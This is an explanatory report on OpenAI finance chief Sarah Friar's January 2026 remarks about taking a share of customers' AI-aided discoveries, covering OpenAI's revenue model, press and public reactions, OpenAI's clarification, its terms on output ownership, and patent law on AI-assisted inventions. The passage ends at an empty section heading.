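# Sarah Friar's January 2026 proposal that OpenAI share in the value of customers' AI-aided discoveries

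## What Sarah Friar proposed and how OpenAI earned its money

In January 2026 Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of the AI company OpenAI, suggested that OpenAI could one day take a share of what its customers earn from discoveries they make with its models. Both times she gave an example, it was a new drug. Under this kind of arrangement, called value sharing, the supplier's pay depends on what the customer gains rather than on how much of the product the customer uses. Friar raised the idea in a post on OpenAI's website on 18 January, on the company's podcast on 19 January, and on a panel at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 21 January.

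OpenAI is a private company based in San Francisco that develops AI models and sells access to them, chiefly through ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in 2022. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that gave it a more conventional for-profit form, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to make raising money easier, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*. Investors valued it at around $500 billion in its latest share sale, as Estrada reported in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (2026). Friar has been its chief financial officer since June 2024.

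### Subscriptions, tokens and advertising

OpenAI first charged for ChatGPT through a subscription at a fixed $20 a month. Friar recalled in the OpenAI Podcast's *State of the AI Industry* (2026) that the company had launched the chatbot and then needed a way to pay for compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, her post of 18 January (Friar, 2026), described the sources of income that followed. Consumers could by then choose among several subscriptions, and companies bought workplace subscriptions for their staff. Friar told the Davos panel that the bank BBVA had gone from 10,000 workplace subscriptions to more than 120,000 (transcript in dig.watch, *Building AI for the Long Term*, 2026). Businesses that wanted more than a subscription allowed could buy credits.

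Software developers instead pay by usage. They connect their own programs to OpenAI's models through an API (application programming interface) and pay for each token, a short piece of text that may be a word or part of one. According to Friar's later post for OpenAI, *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), the model GPT-5.6 Terra cost $2 per million tokens of input and $12 per million tokens of output from the end of July 2026. If a chemist had Terra read 100 million tokens, roughly ten thousand scientific papers, and write 10 million tokens of analysis, the input would cost $200 and the output $120. The $320 total would be the same whether or not the analysis led to a billion-dollar drug.

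API customers' spending grows in proportion to the tokens they use, and a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one of the same length. In the January post, Friar described this spending as growing "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". Customers who gain more may well use more, but only her proposal would link what they pay to the results themselves.

Advertising and commerce were the newest additions. Friar said at Davos that about 95% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, and the service had about 800 million users a week. OpenAI had just announced that it would test advertisements, although Altman had called them "a last resort" in May 2024, according to Business Insider. Friar argued that the company needed a strong business model to bring AI to people who cannot pay for it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'*, 2026). On commerce, she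 wrote in the post that people come to ChatGPT to decide what to buy or where to go, and that helping them act on those decisions benefits both them and the sellers.

### What the revenue figures measure

The post paired OpenAI's annualised revenue with its compute for three years. The last column of the table divides one by the other.

| Year | Annualised revenue | Compute | Revenue per gigawatt |
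|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 gigawatts | $10 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 gigawatts | $10 billion |
| 2025 | over $20 billion | about 1.9 gigawatts | about $10.5 billion |

Compute is measured here in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because a data centre's power draw is a convenient guide to its size. CGTN (2026) equated 30 gigawatts with the needs of roughly 25 million American homes. At that rate, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would supply about 1.6 million homes.

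Friar concluded from the parallel that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that OpenAI would have won customers faster with more compute. Three yearly figures are weak evidence for this, since they fit equally well with the view that growing sales paid for growing compute. Friar herself describes both effects in the business, with compute improving the models, better models bringing in revenue, and revenue paying for the next round of compute.

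Annualised revenue is the latest month's recurring revenue multiplied by twelve, so in a fast-growing company it is well above what the company took in over the year. Friar's post put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $20 billion, while its actual revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, according to a Reuters source cited by CGTN. The two figures are consistent, because a steady climb from $0.5 billion a month at the end of 2024 ($6 billion annualised) to about $1.7 billion a month a year later ($20 billion annualised) adds up to about $13 billion. Friar told the Davos audience that she preferred the annualised figure because it showed "the true load of the business", and so the compute she had to find.

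OpenAI's method of calculating annualized revenue seems to be looser than the textbook definition. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, described it as income from active subscriptions in a given period plus a one-year projection of customer usage based on recent usage. Outsiders have had trouble determining the figure. In October 2026, Mills put it at $50 billion, which was $20 billion below the previously reported figure (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026).

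### Why OpenAI needed more income

Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 OpenAI had signed computing deals with cloud and chip companies worth up to $1.4 trillion over eight years. Spread evenly, that is $175 billion a year, almost nine times the annualised revenue that Friar gave for the end of 2025. The investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how a company with a reported $13 billion of revenue could take on such commitments. Altman answered, "We're doing well more revenue than that" (Ma, 2025). The existing business was not close to covering these commitments by itself. CGTN, citing The Information, reported that the cost of running the models for users rose fourfold in 2025 and that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, fell from 40% to 33%. OpenAI expected to burn cash equal to 57% of its revenue in 2026 and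 again in 2027. Its rival Anthropic forecast about a third for 2026 and 9% for 2027.

Data centres take years to build, and Friar said on the podcast that she had to decide in January 2026 how much compute OpenAI would have in 2028, 2029 and 2030. OpenAI could therefore predict its bills fairly well, but it had only a forecast of the income to pay them. On 28 January Warren (2026), a US senator, wrote to Altman to ask for assurances that OpenAI would not seek a federal bailout if its revenue did not cover its spending. In February OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, a source told Fortune (2026). That is less than $1.4 trillion, though the two figures do not cover the same years.

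OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to press reports that Forlini (2026) collected in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. That was about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's internal expectations. Projected cash burn for the year had reached $45 billion, according to the same reports.

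### Three statements in four days

Most of Friar's post of 18 January reviews three years of growth. The proposal comes late, in a paragraph about what OpenAI might sell beyond its existing products. Friar wrote that new economic models will emerge as AI moves into scientific research, drug discovery, energy systems and financial modelling. She continued, "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." (IP is intellectual property, such as patents, know-how and data.) She compared this to the way the internet evolved. She gave no percentage or date and named no customer. She also did not say explicitly that OpenAI would receive the share, though in a post about OpenAI's income the sentence is hard to read any other way.

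The podcast came out the next day, with the investor Vinod Khosla as the other guest. When the host asked how OpenAI decides how much compute it needs, Friar gave a long answer that moved from the correlation between compute and revenue to chips, products and prices. She brought up licensing only after subscriptions, credits, commerce and advertising. She said she liked the thought that, "longer term", OpenAI might "do licensing models". If OpenAI licensed its technology to a company working on drug discovery, and the company had a breakthrough and the drug took off, OpenAI would get "a license portion of all its sales". She called this "great alignment for us with our customer".

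She then compared the company to a Rubik's cube. OpenAI had started as a single block, with one cloud provider, one chip, one product and one business model. Now it had several of each and could combine them. A fast chip and a coding product could support an expensive subscription. The same chip with image generation could attract more free users, who would give advertisers an audience. She said her aim over the previous year had been to create "strategic options that allow me to keep paying for the compute". Taking a share of a drug's sales was the most distant of these options.

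Friar spoke on the Davos panel "Building AI for the Long Term" on Wednesday 21 January, according to Dig.watch, which published a transcript. She appeared with executives from the investment firm BlackRock, the data-centre company CoreWeave and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. The moderator, Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology news outlet The Information, asked about the progress of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Friar again referred to the Rubik's cube, listed the same pricing methods and said: "ultimately, I think we can do some real value sharing". She gave drug discovery as an example, asking "what if we took a license down the line to the drug" that emerged, and "used that as a way to pay for it"?

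This was the version that spread. Amir Efrati reported it in a newsletter for The Information under the headline "OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries". He was more careful in the text, where he wrote that Friar had "suggested" OpenAI could do this. But he shortened her words to a "license to the drug that is discovered", leaving out "what if" and "down the line". The transcript has some automatic transcription errors, such as "Chet-GPT" for ChatGPT, but it clearly shows that she was speaking hypothetically, as she had on the podcast two days before.

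Friar's firmest statement was the post, which appeared on OpenAI's own site and used the word "will", but it was also her vaguest about what would happen. On the podcast she was much more specific about the mechanism, a portion of a drug's sales, but much less definite that OpenAI would adopt it, and at Davos she only asked a question.

Taken literally, the Davos wording would give OpenAI the strongest claim on the customer's property. On the podcast, Friar described OpenAI licensing its technology to a drug company in return for part of the company's sales. At Davos, she described OpenAI receiving a licence to the customer's drug, which means permission to use something the customer could otherwise withhold. A right to make or sell a medicine is of little use to a software company unless it sells that right to someone else, so Friar probably had the same share of sales in mind both times,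 though a listener who heard only the Davos remark could not have known that. In none of the three places did she announce a product or a change to existing customers' terms, and OpenAI later made clear that it had no such arrangement.

### Licensing, IP-based agreements and outcome-based pricing

The sentence in the post names three kinds of agreement without defining them. They overlap in practice, but an example of each shows that they are different.

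Under a licensing deal, a customer pays for permission to use OpenAI's property. For example, a drug company might pay $10 million a year to run a model that OpenAI had specially trained on chemistry. With a flat fee like this, OpenAI earns the same amount however well the research goes. The fee can also be a percentage of sales, as in Friar's podcast example.

An IP-based agreement gives the supplier rights in the customer's intellectual property, or income from it. A battery manufacturer might agree that OpenAI will co-own the patent on a new material that OpenAI's model helped the manufacturer's chemists find. Or it might keep the patent and pay OpenAI 1% of its sales of batteries that contain the material. This payment would be a royalty, a percentage of a product's sales that goes to someone who contributed to it.

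With outcome-based pricing, the customer pays only when the AI system delivers a result that both sides defined in advance. A retailer might pay one dollar for each customer complaint that the system settles without human help, and nothing for those it fails to settle. OpenAI bears the risk of failure but acquires no claim on anything the retailer owns.

Friar wrote that all of these "will share in the value created", which is only loosely true. A royalty rises and falls with the customer's income. A retailer charged a dollar per settled complaint pays the same whether the complaint came from its best shopper or its worst, and a flat licence fee does not depend on the customer's gains at all. The differences matter because a company could welcome payment by result and still refuse to give a supplier any rights to its patents. Friar's two spoken examples both concerned drugs and pointed to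 a royalty, which is among the most intrusive forms for the customer.

### The argument for a share

Friar never set out her case step by step, but the post and the two spoken remarks contain the parts of one:

1. The price of AI should follow the value that it delivers to the customer.
2. In fields such as drug discovery, that value can be far greater than the cost of using the model.
3. A share of the customer's gains gives the supplier and the customer the same interest.

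It follows that in those fields OpenAI should charge by taking a share, and not only by counting tokens or selling subscriptions.

Friar wrote in the post that "our business model should scale with the value intelligence delivers". In a weak sense, this means that customers who get more out of AI should generally pay more, which a range of subscriptions and usage-based pricing already roughly achieves. A stronger reading is that each customer's payment should track that customer's own gains, which would require a new kind of contract. Friar presented the existing subscriptions, API and advertisements as applications of the principle, which suggests the weak reading, but she then used the same principle to introduce pricing arrangements that need the strong one.

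Friar's choice of fields implies that a discovery is worth far more than the AI used to make it costs. This is plausible for a successful medicine, since the chemist's $320 bill is tiny beside the income from it, and the gap grows as tokens become cheaper. Friar told the Davos panel that the price of a million tokens had dropped from about $33 with GPT-4 to nine cents with GPT-5 mini in a little over two years. That comparison exaggerates the fall, because it sets a large model against a small one, but prices are clearly falling: on 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Under usage-based pricing, a task that needs the same number of tokens brings in less after each price cut, even if the result is worth just as much to the customer. Selling more tokens can make up for this, and so far it has. A share of the result would not depend on the token price, which may be a good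 part of its appeal to a finance chief. But the $320 excludes everything else a drug needs, from laboratory work to clinical trials, and the value of a medicine is less obviously large compared with that total cost.

Friar had a point that sharing in a drug's sales would better align OpenAI's incentives with its customer's. A supplier that charges by the token earns more when the model takes a roundabout route or has to try again, which the customer would rather avoid. If OpenAI's income came from the drug's sales, wasted tokens would be a cost to OpenAI. She had used the same reasoning about a deal with the chip maker AMD, in which OpenAI was the customer and could get a stake in its supplier, the reverse of the drug proposal. AMD had granted OpenAI warrants, which are rights to acquire shares, and OpenAI could end up owning almost 11% of AMD if it bought all the chips in the agreement.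 At Davos she praised this as "a great alignment of incentives", because OpenAI's purchases would raise AMD's value and OpenAI would own part of the increase.

The interests of OpenAI and the drug company would still not be identical. OpenAI would gain from every sale, while the drug company would have to pay for trials, factories and marketing out of what remained. OpenAI's compute bills fall due in the years up to 2030, but a drug that a customer began work on in 2026 would need years of trials before it had any sales to share. Friar allowed for this delay by using the phrases "longer term", "ultimately" and "down the line". A royalty on drugs could therefore help OpenAI meet its spending commitments only late, or indirectly, by persuading investors that the income would come.

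In *Building abundant intelligence*, her post of 31 July, Friar wrote that customers do not buy tokens for their own sake. They want "the scientific question answered" or the software finished, and she argued that the right measure is "the cost of a successful outcome", including retries, errors and human oversight. This is close to the reasoning behind outcome-based pricing, and she conceded that tokens and outcomes are not the same, which the January post had glossed over. But she used the argument to support cheaper and more efficient models, and did not mention a share in customers' discoveries.

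### What Friar left open

Anyone who wanted to turn the January remarks into a contract would have had to settle several matters that she did not touch:

- The rate. She named no percentage, either for drugs or for anything else. On the podcast the base was "all its sales", which is broader than profit, but she gave no sign of whether the portion might be a tenth of one percent or ten percent.
- The trigger. In the podcast example money flows once the drug sells. In the Davos example OpenAI's right attaches to the drug itself, perhaps as early as its discovery. She also did not say how large a part the model must have played for a discovery to count.
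- The customers. The post lists four fields and the spoken examples cover one. Nothing in her words separates a pharmaceutical company with a negotiated contract from a university chemist, or from an inventor with a $20 subscription.
- The relation to existing fees. The share might come on top of what customers already pay for tokens and subscriptions, or it might take their place. "A way to pay for it", the phrase from Davos, could mean that the customer pays for its AI with a licence instead of cash, or that OpenAI pays for its data centres with the proceeds. Altman took up the first possibility on 3 February, when he said that OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" in return, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

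## How customers and commentators reacted, and what OpenAI clarified

The earliest press reports of Friar's idea were calm. After the podcast, Business Insider wrote that she had "floated" licensing models and was "musing" about new ways to make money. Her example was a drug company that licensed OpenAI's technology, but Business Insider described the idea a little more broadly, as a share of sales "if a customer's product takes off".

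Nobody on the Davos stage took up the drug example. According to the transcript on dig.watch, the moderator, Jessica Lessin, next asked whether OpenAI was building its own data centres, and when she returned to its business model, she asked about advertising. Bloomberg Law also led its report of the panel with advertising. The drug example became news through Lessin's publication, The Information.

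### From a question to a plan

The "Plans to Take a Cut" headline in The Information presented Friar's question as a plan and extended her single example, a drug, to discoveries of every kind. Amir Efrati was more careful in the text below it, where he kept to drug discovery and wrote that OpenAI "could, for instance," take a licence. But in his next sentence he said this meant OpenAI "would take a profit-sharing stake" in the gains its AI creates for customers. He also left out Friar's phrase "a way to pay for it", without which most readers would picture an extra charge.

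People without a subscription could read only the headline and the opening. The rest of the newsletter made the idea look less strange, judging by a passage that a user called jpster copied into a thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers (jpster, in *OpenAI to Take a Percentage from Customer AI-Assisted R&D Outcomes*). In that passage, Efrati pointed out that older AI drug-discovery firms such as Recursion already had contracts promising them large payments if their technology identified a successful drug, though few if any had yet identified one. He added that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had held talks with young biotechnology companies about data licensing or partnerships.

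Other outlets repeated the headline without this background. Newsquawk's *OpenAI plans to take a cut of customers' AI-aided discoveries* repeated it for financial traders and described "OpenAI's move" as an important shift in how AI companies make money. Hospitality Today's *OpenAI plans to take a cut of customers’ AI-aided discoveries* (2026) used the same headline on a hotel trade site on 23 January. Its text said only that OpenAI was "considering" the idea, but added that the share would go beyond subscription and usage fees, which Friar had not said. Rude Vulture's *OpenAI wants more money, and plans to take a share of products* extended the plan to anything "created with ChatGPT", which, read literally, would include a novel or a phone app.

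The news summary site Feedbagel made the strongest claim. Its *OpenAI Considers Revenue-Sharing Model for Customer AI-Assisted Discoveries* said that OpenAI was reportedly developing a percentage charge on customers' innovations, and that the plan was "still under internal discussion". One quotation on the page has a Chinese verb in the middle of an English sentence, so the story had probably been translated into Chinese and then machine-translated back into English. According to a list that one commenter pasted into the Hacker News thread, OpenAI would charge for discoveries including new alloys, circuit designs and "even new products incubated by startups".

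Friar had made her remarks under her own name, in a post, on a podcast and in front of an audience, but by this stage some readers thought the story was a leak. When a commenter in the thread asked whether the claims had credible sources, jpster replied that stories of this type usually rely on anonymous sources.

The proposal came at a bad time for Friar. OpenAI had announced its advertising tests only the week before, and Efrati opened his newsletter with them. Friar had also caused an outcry earlier by saying at a conference that the US government could "backstop" the financing of AI investments, meaning support it if the money ran short. Malik reported in *OpenAI CFO's 'Government Backstop' Remark Sparks Online Fury* that she later said she had meant the whole AI sector, not just OpenAI. People who already thought the company was short of money could easily believe that it would now try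 to claim their inventions.

### What people objected to

Critics complained most often that OpenAI would be charging for other people's work. The Hindustan Times, an Indian newspaper, gave this complaint the most space. Other sites reposted its article, including Infinity Compliance in *A finder’s fee for success you found yourself*. The title echoes a post on X by Saad Naja, founder of PiP World, who wrote that users would be paying for a subscription and then "giving them a finder's fee for our own work". Developers on Hacker News made the same point. One said OpenAI sounded like the "idea guy" who claims a share after others have done all the work. Another compared it to a publisher who wants part of a reader's salary because the reader once studied its textbooks. A third asked whether he would get a cut for having helped supply the training data.

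These comparisons are fair to the headline but less fair to Friar's example. A textbook publisher sells its book at a fixed price and has no further agreement with the reader. Friar's podcast example began with a licence between OpenAI and a drug company, which the company could refuse. The complaint about paying twice also assumes that the share would come on top of the ordinary fees, but Friar had left that open.

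The Hindustan Times article closed by asking whether OpenAI, if it deserves part of its customers' successes, will also help the ones that fail. This too depends partly on whether a royalty would replace OpenAI's usual fees or be added to them. Suppose ten companies each use $1 million worth of AI and only one finds a drug. If OpenAI charges all ten as usual and then takes a royalty from the winner, the customers carry the whole cost of failure. If the royalty replaces the fees, OpenAI would share the losses of the nine unsuccessful companies by supplying them with $9 million worth of AI for nothing, though it still would not pay for their laboratories or failed trials.

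Other objections concerned whether customers would agree. *OpenAI's 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise* (2026), by the technology analysts Constellation Research, found Friar's argument interesting but remarked that pricing by outcome or value usually suits the seller: "Customers? Not so much." It gave no reason and did not distinguish payment by result, which a customer might welcome, from a royalty, which leaves the customer unable to know in advance how much the AI will cost.

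Hacker News commenter 3eb7988a1663 predicted that the idea would "tank adoption" in fields that depend on intellectual property. The commenter claimed to have heard, "from the pharma side", discussions with other technology companies that had insisted on a share of the revenue from discoveries, and wrote, "Nothing has ever killed discussions so quickly."

Others asked how OpenAI could collect. One developer argued that it could not enforce a claim, because nobody can hold copyright in what a language model writes. But OpenAI would not need copyright to claim a royalty if the customer had agreed by contract to pay one. The Hindustan Times article questioned how OpenAI would learn that a successful product had begun in ChatGPT. This is a serious obstacle for ordinary accounts, and one reason to doubt that OpenAI ever meant the proposal to cover them.

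The idea had a few defenders in the thread. A user called changoplatanero wrote that people were "way misinterpreting" OpenAI, which could propose joint ventures with shared rewards, but only where both sides found this attractive. When asked why a customer would, the user conceded that this would be rare and that OpenAI had yet to announce such a deal. Another commenter suggested that it might work if OpenAI paid for a very large number of tokens. A third thought that newcomers with nothing to lose would accept terms that established companies refused.

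### Armstrong's warning about dependence

Paul Armstrong, a columnist for the London business newspaper City AM, thought most critics were worrying about the wrong thing and blamed "frothy headlines" for the panic. He wrote in *OpenAI’s real IP play* that employees who use ChatGPT to draft emails or test ideas do not give up ownership of their work, and he considered negotiated sharing reasonable in pharmaceutical research and other large research programmes. He thought companies should instead be concerned about how much they had come to depend on OpenAI.

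Armstrong argued that OpenAI needs more money than £20 subscriptions can bring in. Meanwhile, ChatGPT has spread through research, internal analysis and customer service, often without management deciding to adopt it, and in places it does work that junior staff used to do. The more work a company rebuilds around ChatGPT, the harder it is to leave. OpenAI can then change its prices, licences or data terms, and a stock-market listing would give it more reason to do so. Armstrong warned that "by the time the change feels obvious, the choices will already have been narrowed", and advised companies to find out where the software had replaced human judgement and how easily they could reverse that.

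Armstrong's worry is more careful than the one in the headlines, but it is a prediction. He gave no case in which OpenAI had changed its terms to claim a customer's work. The danger he describes also doesn't require a claim on intellectual property, since a supplier can raise the price of tokens if its customers cannot leave. How far OpenAI could go would depend on how easily its customers could switch to a rival's model.

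### How alarmed were companies?

There is good evidence that the idea annoyed people online, but very little that it alarmed large companies. The main source for the claim of alarm is the Hindustan Times article, which described "a mild sense of panic among the global AI adopters" who had come across Friar's post. It named no companies, and the only person it quoted in protest was Naja. It predicted that such worries would probably make businesses reconsider using OpenAI's products, but called it "very unlikely" that OpenAI would demand a share of profits from consumers. The article's full headline, which Telecom Live's *OpenAI's new business model* reproduced, conveyed neither point.

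The other reactions came from a columnist, an analyst firm and a Hacker News thread with 24 comments. No drug company, large corporate customer or lawyer commented by name in any of this coverage. The comment about failed negotiations is the most relevant to Friar's proposal, because it concerns drug companies that had faced such a demand. But its author is anonymous, does not say in what role they heard the discussions, and was talking about suppliers other than OpenAI.

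The drug industry's silence does not show that it was content, because a company that disliked the idea could tell OpenAI so in private and had little reason to publicly attack a supplier over a charge that did not yet exist. Drug companies' later actions are a slightly better guide. In April 2026 OpenAI released an early version of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, to some business customers. The drugmaker Amgen and the vaccine maker Moderna were among the first users, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes on Google With New AI Model Aimed at Drug Discovery* (2026). The January headlines therefore did not deter at least two companies with a great deal of intellectual property, though they might still have refused a royalty.

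### Kevin Weil's clarification

Kevin Weil responded for OpenAI in a post on X in late January. He was vice-president of OpenAI for Science, the part of the company building an AI platform for scientific research, according to Cisco's *Discovery & AI*. He had previously been OpenAI's chief product officer, responsible for turning its models into products such as ChatGPT and the API. He had an obvious interest in reassuring scientists who feared for their discoveries, since they were the customers he was trying to win.

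His post made four points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*:

- Friar had been referring to interest that OpenAI had heard from large organisations in licensing or IP-based partnerships.
- OpenAI was open to creative ways of working with partners and aligning incentives.
- This was "not something we're doing today".
- Any future arrangement would be a bespoke agreement with a company, and "not something that would impact individual users".

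The Decoder's report of the correction had mistakes. It called Weil a researcher and attributed the disputed sentence from Friar's post to "Sarah Weil". It also presented Weil's post as a reply to Friar's, without mentioning Davos.

Weil's account fits the podcast best, where Friar had talked about licensing OpenAI's technology to a drug company. It fits her post less well, because she had written about what the new agreements "will" do, while Weil described only what might happen if OpenAI ever made one. Weil also cited interest from large organisations, which he did not name and Friar had not mentioned in any of her three statements. His claim could be true even if the Hacker News commenter was right about drug companies, because a company can want a partnership with OpenAI and still end talks if asked for a royalty.

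### Which fears it answered

Weil addressed the most widespread fear, that OpenAI would automatically claim part of whatever people made with ChatGPT. If a share requires a custom agreement, an inventor with a $20 subscription who hasn't signed one owes only the subscription fee. OpenAI's standard terms supported this reading. The March 2026 version, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Terms of Use (ROW)*, gave the user, rather than OpenAI, ownership of the output. A custom agreement could also require the customer to report its sales, which would largely explain how OpenAI would learn of a success.

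He was less explicit about customers between individual users and large organisations. The Decoder described his post as a response to reports about "individual users, entrepreneurs, or scientists", but the assurance it quoted covers only individual users. By the same reasoning, a university laboratory or a ten-person company on standard terms should be safe unless it is asked to sign a different agreement.

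The word "today" leaves Armstrong's worry unresolved, because Weil did not promise that the standard terms would stay the same. A post on X describes what the company is doing and intends to do, and is much weaker protection than a contract clause.

Weil said the idea was for large customers, but they got the least reassurance. The Hindustan Times article had asked what choice they would have if OpenAI came to them with a revenue-sharing deal, and calling such deals "bespoke" does not answer that. An individually negotiated deal could still be hard to refuse if, for instance, OpenAI offered its best scientific model only to companies that accepted a royalty. There is no sign that OpenAI planned this. Weil described customers approaching OpenAI, which suggests the opposite, but he did not rule it out.

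OpenAI had not dropped the idea, however. When Sam Altman discussed royalties on 3 February, he said, as Weil had, that the company had no such partnerships at present (Bloomberg Law). But he argued that scientific discovery with AI might need so much capital that "maybe we think of ourselves as an investor in some ...". The remark appears in Semafor's *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties deal won’t work*, where Reed Albergotti predicted that drug companies would reject the offer.

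## Who owns a discovery made with an AI model

Reactions to Friar's remarks treated three legal questions as one: who owns the text a model produces, who owns the patent on a resulting invention, and who has a right to part of the income. The answers can differ. A drug company might own both the text and the patent and still owe an AI laboratory 2% of its sales because it promised that share in a contract.

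A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. Friar had mentioned a share of sales and a licence. Under either, the customer would still own the discovery, but many critics assumed that OpenAI wanted this kind of ownership for itself.

### Output under OpenAI's terms

In its contracts, OpenAI calls what a user types or uploads "input" and what the model returns "output". Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users that took effect on 1 January 2026, the user keeps any rights in the input and owns the output, as far as the law allows. OpenAI also transfers to the user all its "right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. OpenAI may have no rights to transfer, since some output, such as a bare list of molecules, may not qualify for copyright.

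This clause settles ownership only between OpenAI and the user, and it does not make the output exclusive. OpenAI warns that other people may receive similar output, and it does not transfer their output to anyone else. Two chemists who ask similar questions could therefore each own the same list.

OpenAI keeps some rights. It may use consumers' input and output to run and improve its services, including to train its models unless the user opts out. It may also use feedback without paying, and users may not use the output to develop competing models. A chemist who does not opt out might help train a model that her competitors also use, but OpenAI has no right to a share of what she earns.

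Companies and developers have a different contract, the Services Agreement. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The customer again "owns all Output", according to the text in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. The May 2025 version limited OpenAI's use of customers' material more tightly than its consumer terms do. OpenAI could use the material only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and needed the customer's explicit agreement to use it to improve its services. OpenAI also acquired no intellectual property rights in the material except those the agreement expressly gave it.

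In a version of its terms for the US government, which the General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI also agreed not to use the customer's material "for commercial advantage" without explicit consent. A large drug company could ask for the same commitment.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products and override the main contract where the two conflict. The 13 November 2026 update included no royalty or claim on discoveries. Its exceptions to the user's ownership are minor, such as ChatGPT's voice recordings and material from other companies' apps. Ten months after Friar's remarks, the standard terms were still consistent with Kevin Weil's assurance that OpenAI was not taking a share.

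### How OpenAI could change its terms

OpenAI promises consumers at least 30 days' notice, by email or inside the product, of any change that materially harms them. Other changes take effect as soon as OpenAI posts them. A user who objects must stop using the service.

Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to give business customers at least 30 days' notice of any update it judged to have a material effect on them, unless the law required a faster change. Customers accepted the update by continuing to use the service after that. An order form lists what the customer is buying and prevails over the rest of the agreement. Most updates did not apply to an order form that both sides had already signed, but companies that ordered through an automated web page did not have this protection.

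In theory, OpenAI could add a royalty clause to its standard terms with a month's notice. But a court might refuse to enforce such an unusual term against a consumer who was unaware of it. OpenAI would also struggle to apply the clause to earlier output, because it has already transferred its rights in that output.

OpenAI could more easily introduce a royalty with a new product. Under the May 2025 agreement, updated terms for a service launched after the customer signed its order form applied from the customer's first use of that service. If OpenAI released a chemistry model in 2027 with a royalty attached, a drug company with an older contract could keep using ChatGPT as before, but it might accept the royalty by trying the new model. Companies that let their scientists turn on new features without asking the legal department would be most at risk.

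The *Commercial Terms of Service* of Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, similarly give the customer ownership of the output. Anthropic disclaims any rights in it and may not train models on it. Anthropic transfers its own rights only if the customer complies with the terms, while OpenAI's Services Agreement does not attach that condition to its transfer. However, Anthropic states that changes to its terms will not apply retroactively, and most take effect 30 days after it posts them.

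Anthropic also promises to defend customers against claims that its models' output infringes someone else's intellectual property, but not if the customer makes or uses a patented invention that appears in the output. Owning the output may be worth little on its own. If a model lists a molecule that another company has patented, the customer owns the list but cannot sell the molecule without that company's permission.

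### Who counts as the inventor

In the US a patent belongs first to the inventor. Employees of research companies normally sign contracts that transfer their inventions to the employer. A model maker without a contract giving it rights would therefore have to show that it or its model was an inventor.

US courts have ruled that an AI model cannot be an inventor on a patent. Thaler, a developer of AI systems, applied for two patents that listed a program called DABUS as the sole inventor, and the patent office refused. In August 2022 the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, upheld the refusal and held that an inventor must be a human being, as summarised in Justia's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). A company therefore cannot be an inventor either. The court did not decide whether people could patent inventions they made with AI's help, according to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit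 Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022).

The patent office first tried to answer this question in February 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explained that the office used the Pannu factors, a test from a 1998 court case. An inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work. The contribution must also be significant relative to the whole invention and go beyond explaining what experts already know. Courts had developed this test to decide which of several people were joint inventors, and the office applied it to a person working with a machine.

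In November 2025 the office withdrew that approach. Under the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), AI-assisted inventions face the same test as any others, and an examiner would reason roughly as follows:

1. Only people can be inventors. The examiner should reject an application that lists an AI system, even as a joint inventor.
2. If one person worked with AI, that person must have conceived the invention. This means forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough.
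3. The idea must be so clear that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. The inventor must also be able to describe it in detail.
4. If several people worked on the invention, the Pannu factors decide which of them are joint inventors. Their use of AI makes no difference.

The office compared AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. It accepted that they may "generate ideas", but said they remain tools of the person who conceived the invention. It also generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. Difficult questions about inventorship are therefore more likely to arise later, when a competitor challenges a valuable patent in court, where judges would not have to follow the office's guidance.

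The rule is hardest to apply to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (June 2026) said agents were generating inventions faster than patent offices could define who owned them. Atamewan's *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (November 2026) argued that investors should treat uncertainty about the AI's contribution as a separate risk when they value a patent. A buyer who follows this advice would pay less for a drug patent if the seller could not show which ideas came from its own chemists.

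The European Patent Office and the UK's Intellectual Property Office also accepted only natural persons as inventors in 2022, according to Jones Day, as did China's patent office. South Africa had granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in 2021. An Australian court also accepted an AI inventor that year, but its decision was overturned on appeal in 2022. The ownership clause in OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* opens with the same wording as the terms for other countries, so a European user starts from much the same position.

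### What OpenAI could claim, with and without a contract

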